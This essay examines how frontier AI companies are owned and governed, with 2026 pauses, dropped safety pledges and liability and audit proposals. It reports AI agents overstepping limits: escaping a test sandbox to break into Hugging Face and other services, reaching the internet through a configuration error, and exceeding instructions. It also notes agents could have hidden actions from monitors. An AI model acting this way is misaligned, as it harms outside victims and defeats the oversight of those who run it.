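OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory without shareholders. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. The cap mattered for safety because it limited how much investors could gain if the company beat its competitors. Once an investor had received her $1 billion, she would gain nothing more if the company rushed a risky model to market.

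The non-profit's directors could also dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty. The directors gave no specific safety reason, so we can't tell what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous release. But staff who can work elsewhere can evidently defeat a board even when it has all the legal power it needs.

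In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

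The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. A four-person safety committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, kept its authority to halt the release of an unsafe system. Kolter can attend the for-profit company's board meetings but is not a member of its board. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, so outsiders can't judge how willing it is to use its authority.

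### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. That status lets its directors put safety ahead of profit, but the public can't force them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a company for neglecting its public purpose. Anthropic added another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

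In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company set out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% on most other matters | No |
| A | The public, and the founders individually | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
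| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace the directors it elects, and the new directors could then dismiss him. The Trust has elected directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but there is no public case of it removing one or overruling management on safety.

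Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the Trust's four current trustees: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None made a career in AI research, so they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to learn that a model was dangerous.

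The founders' special share expires after a 90-day period with fewer than three founders at the company, followed by a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Until then, it protects the founders from shareholders but gives the public less protection from the founders, so it does more for the second safety task (removing the gain from cutting safety) than for the sixth (leaving no owner with unchecked power).

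### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt the people who do have votes. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

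Contracts for computing power may put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing, and a long pause would make that harder.

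Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $79 billion more from the share sale. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments three times over, even with no revenue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, similarly argued on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to take as long as necessary over training and release, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure".

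A stock market listing also forces a company to disclose its risks. International Business Times cites a report that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against. This amounts to admitting that the first safety task, making developers pay for the harm they cause, would fail in the worst case.

OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing in September and was still a private company that December. *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) linked the decision to safety. But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had already reported in June that Altman might wait for a higher valuation, so the delay is poor evidence of restraint. By November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for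 an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

### Promises that companies took back

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not prevent the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

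The new condition makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. It also resembles the reasoning of Venkatesh's second chief executive at Alphabet. This reasoning has some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and would lose money by deciding that it is.

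OpenAI gave itself similar flexibility in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2024, it had also disbanded a research team less than a year after promising the team a fifth of its computing power for work on controlling superintelligent AI. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to products.

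The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

Voluntary rules can also become stricter. OpenAI tightened its standards in August 2026, after its agents had attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in the briefing on the change, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance" and to prepare for similar development elsewhere. Because these rules are voluntary, a company can loosen them again when a competitor catches up.

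### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests to measure what they could do.

Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, contained it, and made it public without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, a week after it had ended, and announced this the next day. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and during the attack OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible.

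Kolter's committee could not have prevented the damage by withholding approval for a release, because the damage occurred during internal testing. China's rules for public AI services have the same weakness. The fourth safety task therefore requires somebody who watches training and testing as they happen and can stop them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents rogue. She argued that they were doing what a badly designed test rewarded. She may be right about the cause, but the company still failed to notice that its test was harming outsiders.

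Disclosure improved afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One well-defended victim seems to have exposed a problem that many others had missed or not disclosed.

### The pauses of 2026

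Several companies held back work or products after incidents or worrying tests.

| Company | What it held back | Reported reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stricter security requirements | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Security and alignment problems | Several weeks for the training; disclosed 31 August |
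| Meta | A Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Length not announced; disclosed by 15 September |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended; announced 28 September |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the company's largest run. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned his company's delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to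 ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The pauses were costly. OpenAI said its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." But smaller training runs continued during the August pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September over security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, connected the pause with disclosures that agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by visiting government websites without authorisation. In October the company attributed the pause to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then used teams of agents to look for other ways out. The Tribune's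 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents found unknown software flaws and escaped from their restricted environments. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart frontier AI training, and the public learned of the restart only on 23 October. The day before, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review of the company's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An inspector with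 the power to approve the restart could have checked the repairs before training resumed.

### How much restraint the pauses demonstrate

Most of the pauses followed a failure that had already embarrassed the company, and OpenAI could hardly have kept using a test environment from which its agents had just escaped. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because it came before any public release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models but exceeded its authority too often.

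Commercial caution can also explain that decision. A business that asks an agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to move money, so a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and could keep selling it while working on the successor.

Harm to outsiders is a harder test, because customers have little reason to pay to prevent it. In August OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra over its hacking abilities and voluntarily told the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some customers would pay for a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and the victims would be other people. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted a commercial cost to protect outsiders, although a major attack by its customers would also have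 damaged its reputation and invited regulation. The rollout began less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

Investors did not punish the companies as Venkatesh's example of the altruistic Alphabet would predict. After two pauses and a cancelled launch, OpenAI was still negotiating to raise about $30 billion at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion. Anthropic called for the industry to slow down in September and completed its record share sale in November. Capitalism therefore allows pauses of a few weeks, at least when investors are eager and the leading companies stop at around the same time. Nobody has tested whether investors would tolerate a year-long pause, or a pause by one company while its rivals kept training.

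### What the companies ask for

The main AI companies have asked for help to slow down. By August all the frontier companies had joined a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios noted that they preferred the mild word "pacing" to anything that implied a stop. Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment research. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a fifteenth of the one extra year at the low end of Amodei's range.

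The news agency ANI summarised three steps that Amodei proposed: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down on its own. He adds that Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as necessary, but that promise is unenforced and hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's account.

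The companies have not obtained the second step, which would remove the gain from racing. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help with the third safety task, giving overseers true information, but none of them limits how fast anyone trains a model. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, unlike one that broke a binding audit or licensing law.

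The simplest reading of these requests is that the companies expect restraint to fail if each has to practise it alone. This reading fits the race model, as well as Anthropic's decisions to drop its pledge in February and to call for a coordinated slowdown in September.

A less charitable reading is that established companies want protection from competitors. If a team of resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on the team, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half. Exempting small developers from the rule would remove this disadvantage. An agreement about pace could also work like a cartel. Limiting only the largest training runs, with no discussion of prices or customers, would reduce that risk.

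The companies' positions in the race don't show which reading is right. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the months around the essay, and a company that has fallen behind gains from a general slowdown. But Altman supported the idea just after OpenAI had launched a stronger model. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, who dismisses warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that faster development requires. Since self-interest can lead a company to either position, a better test of each proposal is whether it would bind the company that makes it. How the companies lobby on actual bills is another check on their sincerity.

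### Evidence from only one kind of owner

All of these incidents happened at private companies, and no comparable state-run frontier laboratory publishes reports of its own incidents. We therefore cannot say whether a state-run laboratory would have paused sooner or for longer, or whether it would have disclosed the incidents at all.

The private record is also incomplete, since it consists mainly of what companies chose to disclose and what victims or outside evaluators discovered. A company with few known incidents may have been careful, or it may have disclosed little. Hugging Face could expose the July attack because it was independent of OpenAI and free to speak. If a state laboratory's agents broke into a private company, the victim might expose that too, unless secrecy laws prevented it. If they broke into another part of the same government, the public might not find out for decades,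 as happened with the deliberate release of radioactive iodine at Hanford.

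## Reforms that keep AI companies private

OpenAI decided for itself when its frontier training could resume in October 2026. Institutional reform would give a regulator, a court or an insurer some of the authority over such decisions, while shareholders would still own the company.

One argument for stopping at these reforms is that a regulator can close a laboratory without admitting a failure of its own if it doesn't own the laboratory. The US Atomic Energy Commission could not do this because it owned the laboratories it oversaw. Having several independent companies also prevents any one of them from controlling all of the most capable AI, and one company may expose another, as Hugging Face exposed the July attack. And if markets fail because prices leave out harm to outsiders, a government can add the cost of that harm to prices and leave the rest of the market alone.

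Adding an incentive to a market is harder than it sounds. People in a market trade for their own reasons, with no shared goal that a government could edit, so a government can change only what is profitable. A fine for every reported accident, for example, gives companies a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason not to report them.

### A technology that many people will have

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper argues that if people survive highly transformative AI, either one coalition will control the technology worldwide or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as powerful technologies have before. Nuclear weapons could have given one country control of the world in the 1940s, but no country achieved it. Once many people have advanced AI, some will be reckless or malicious. He thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely to start with someone following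 the best safety practices of the day.

If he is right, changing who owns the five or six leading companies would solve little, because it would not bind the next developer. Inspectors, incident reports and emergency stockpiles would still be useful whoever that developer was.

The nuclear comparison may mislead because AI, unlike a bomb, could help to build its own successor, and a developer whose AI did so might pull away from everyone else. Casper's point about best practices also assumes that those practices work, which the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that alignment is an unsolved problem, so a developer could take every recognised precaution and still release a dangerous model. The choice of legal instrument therefore depends heavily on whether effective practices exist. The law can require them if they do, but otherwise it has to give developers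 a reason to discover them or to wait until somebody does.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil would use liability to supply that reason. Under current American law, the victim of an AI accident would usually have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it skipped a reasonable precaution. Courts interpret this narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. They would probably not ask whether a developer should have released its model at all. Weil wants strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. This rule already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

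Strict liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At the usual American value of $10 million a life, such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, five times Anthropic's brief valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A bankrupt company would pay nothing for further deaths, and nobody could sue after extinction.

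Weil's solution is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He would use them to charge a developer for the catastrophe that might have happened, at the moment when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers and deceives people into taking part. The injured patients sue, and the court makes the developer pay for the wider risk as well as for their injuries. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

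S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm that no lawsuit could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model. C_P is this plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

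Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths, so at $10 million a life, N is $1 billion. If the model's ordinary damage comes to $50 million, a hospital that suffered $5 million of it receives a tenth of N, or $100 million, on top of compensation for its loss. That $100 million falls to $50 million if the precautions that would have protected the hospital do only half as much as average to prevent the catastrophe. This adjustment discourages developers from preventing small accidents in ways that leave the large danger in place.

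The result depends heavily on N. Adding a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people raises N to $81 billion and the hospital's award to $8.1 billion. Weil replies that juries needn't be exact, because random errors would still leave developers expecting to pay about the right amount. But the errors won't be random if juries as a whole think extinction absurd or are terrified of it. Every award will then be wrong in the same direction, and there is no record of past extinctions to correct them against.

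Weil's scheme also works only if near misses are common. If 1,000 of them occur for every catastrophe, the damages for each need to equal only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, so $10 billion of cover per accident is enough for a harm of $10 trillion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the same cover is enough only for a harm of $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. Weil concedes in a reply under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his scheme would not work well if developers expected few near misses, and a model that hid its aims until it could achieve them might produce none.

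American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The hospital's $50 million award is ten times its compensation, and its $100 million award is twenty times. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but it could not simply override the constitutional limit.

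Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use liability mainly to fill gaps until governments pass proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His case is good when accidents are frequent and traceable and the developer knows more than any official about preventing them, but weak for a first accident that nobody survives.

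Liability is another reason to keep developers private. Weil notes that the law generally shields governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to politics than to money. The risk of financial ruin that worries a company's investors would therefore hardly affect how a ministry behaves.

### Insurers and rivals as supervisors

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before training or releasing an advanced model, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get an affordable policy would have to wait. An outside insurer could therefore delay a model before it caused any harm, which a lawsuit cannot do.

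Insurers estimate risk well when they have past losses to work from. A firm that covers 10,000 houses knows roughly how many will burn next year, but it has no comparable record for a $10 billion AI accident. If the yearly chance of one is one in 1,000, the premium must be at least $10 million, and if it is one in 100, at least $100 million. The developer will buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, and that insurer may be the most mistaken. Insurers also have no financial incentive to account for damage above the policy limit, because under a $10 billion policy, a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 billion.

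In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the law student Friedman (2025) proposes that when an accident causes more damage than the responsible company can pay for, the other frontier companies cover the excess. Riskier companies would pay more, with risk measured by a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue. Because each company could lose money from a competitor's accident, it would have reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them. This is one of the few liability proposals that directly address the race between AI companies.

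It does less for the victims of a catastrophe. Five companies of equal size can pay five times as much as one, but that would cover little of the harm from an event on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate Friedman cites. An AI catastrophe would also probably bring down the share prices of all the AI companies at once, just when they had to pay.

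### Auditors whom developers choose

Governments struggle to hire people who understand the newest models. Hadfield and Clark (2023) therefore propose in *Regulatory Markets* that private firms do most of the regulating. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) The government would choose an outcome, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make a biological weapon, and license several private regulators whose methods achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could switch to a cheaper or quicker one. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence.

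A developer will prefer a lenient regulator if the government fails to notice the leniency. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, with no formal government oversight and little fear of lawsuits over their errors. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and Hadfield and Clark add that two or three companies would hardly provide enough business for several competing regulators.

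How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulator that decides whether to spend one unit of profit on good tests. Developers see its decision and, in the case the paper focuses on, behave safely only if the tests are good. Suppose the government pays the regulator a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches. If the regulator invests in good tests, developers behave safely, so it earns no bounties and loses the unit it spent. It therefore stops investing, and developers no longer behave safely.

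Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. If the payment is g and good tests cost 1 unit, a regulator with good tests earns g − 1, while one with bad tests misses the unsafe developers and earns nothing. Any payment above 1 then makes good tests more profitable. This holds only if the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share q of them, a regulator with bad tests still earns (1 − q)g on average, so the payment has to exceed 1/q. A government that finds a quarter of the misses must therefore pay more than 4 units instead of more than 1. A government that relies on private regulators thus still needs its own experts.

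### What the law provides

Legislators have mostly required disclosure so far. The table shows five laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | What it does | When it applies | Safety tasks it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makes developers of the largest general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | True information; halting in time |
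| California SB 53 | Requires published safety protocols and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers | Since January 2026 | True information |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires published safety protocols, and incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | True information |
| California SB 813 | Sets up a way to designate independent organisations that assess AI models | Signed September 2026 | True information |
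| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards of independence | Signed September 2026 | True information |

The European law is the strongest of the five. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $68 billion, about Anthropic's current rate, the maximum is roughly $2 billion. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. By December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

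*California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) describes SB 53 as forcing major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols. The law carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size will not make a developer pay for the harm it causes, though the embarrassment of a public case might have more effect.

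California's two newer laws organise the supply of auditors. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the state will qualify and designate assessors under SB 813. CIO Dive reports that the register under AB 1405 will set standards of independence, transparency and integrity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explains that most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. Unless these two set their own dates, they will take effect at the same time as New York's law, and nobody could have enforced any of the three by December 2026. Qualified auditors will improve safety only if developers are required to hire them or choose to do so.

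### Anthropic's plan for blocking a model

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, a power that American law does not provide. The company had taken a different position in 2024, when, as Weil recounts, it told California's legislators that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It now argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

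The plan covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer would have to test its models for these dangers, publish summaries of the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the full report, question the company, use its most capable models and publish a review. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

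- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it had corrected the fault or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers several optional limits on this power. One would make the agency go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe is imminent. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so officials who thought a model dangerous could not stop it if both the developer and a qualified evaluator called it safe.

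The plan would therefore depend heavily on the evaluator's honesty. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases, and that a common fund pay them. These are sensible responses to Hadfield and Clark's concern about leniency. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a rival plan in which the evaluator cannot block a release. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan depends on threshold definitions and assessors that do not yet exist. Part of this objection also applies to Anthropic's plan, which would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months, even though Anthropic admits that no mature system of such evaluators exists.

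Anthropic's proposed thresholds are precise but could become outdated. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Friedman warned in 2025, before Anthropic made its proposal, that a fixed size limit can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today will take 10^25 in two years and no longer exceed the threshold. Anthropic accepts that this may happen and suggests a yearly review and perhaps a threshold based on capabilities. But to apply a capability threshold, officials would have to test small developers' models as well.

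Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds are evidence against that charge, since they would exempt most start-ups. But they would also exempt a dangerous model from a company too small to meet them.

The power to block a model's release is only as effective as the tests used to identify dangerous models. If ten models in a hundred are dangerous and the tests catch eight, the other two go on sale with official approval. A test can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark report, for example, that Chinese standards require a chatbot to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. A model could pass and still be able to hack into a bank, or it could behave well only because it detected that it was being tested.

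### Stopping a training run and slowing a race

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, while Anthropic's plan would give a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The attack might not have qualified as one, because the definition requires stolen or tampered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), catastrophic harm, physical injury, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The plan requires risk reports to cover models used inside the company, but its remedies restrict releases and use and do not mention training.

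To halt training in time, reformers would have to put an inspector inside the laboratory, with live access to its records and the power to order a short pause on suspicion alone. A court could review the order within days, and a longer pause could require stronger evidence. Both leading companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests a developer can survive a short one. So this reform looks feasible, although no company has offered to let an evaluator pause its work.

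Removing the incentive to cut safety is harder. If every developer must pass the same tests before selling a model, none can reach customers sooner by skipping them. But a company can still gain by training faster than its rivals, and Weil lists races between developers among the problems that liability may not solve. A domestic law could limit the size or speed of the largest training runs for every developer, but neither Anthropic's plan nor any of the five laws does this.

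Such a limit would bind only developers within the country's reach, and Weil expects strict rules to tempt some of them to move. A government has some influence over foreign companies that want to sell to its residents, as Europe does by requiring them to obey the European law. Hadfield and Clark hope for private regulators licensed in many countries, an arrangement that would not require the United States and China to agree on standards. But a Chinese company that sells only at home, or a military laboratory that sells nothing, could ignore both the European law and the private regulators. Slowing those developers would require a treaty that let each government check the other's largest training runs, and inspectors would need the same access whether a company or a ministry owned the computers.

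## Proposals to change who owns frontier AI

A regulator can stop a company from releasing a model, but the shareholders still keep the profits and choose what to build. Proposals to change ownership would give the public some of the profits, some of the control, or both. They range from giving a government non-voting shares to replacing the companies with one project jointly owned by several countries.

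### Shares without votes

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with small steps such as subsidies, public contracts and equity stakes, and so has already begun. He suggests that governments take small, non-voting stakes in AI companies that benefit from public computers or defence contracts. He thinks the companies would gain too, because people who share the profits may trust them more.

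OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to reports in July (Deutscher, 2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has since sought, the stake would be worth $70 billion. If the government paid out 5 per cent of that value each year, every American would receive about $10 a year.

The Trump administration already invests in private companies on an unusual scale. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists holdings that include the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries, but mentions no stake in a frontier developer. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of Intel and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. When TIME magazine asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to Stan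 (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports. In early December 2026 he was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia.

A non-voting government stake in an AI company could make it harder for the government to halt a dangerous model. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a government that owns shares is like a referee with a stake in the teams. The value of the government's Intel stake rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A president who presents gains in the government's shares as an achievement has a reason not to delay a model if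 the delay would lower the share price.

OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Anthropic has suggested a national fund that could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread its wealth. Only Anthropic's wording implies influence over what companies do. A fund that only shares income can help with part of the fifth safety task but not with the first four, because an annual payment doesn't compensate a hospital that an AI agent has attacked, slow down a rival, reveal a test result or stop a training run.

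### Half of every large AI company

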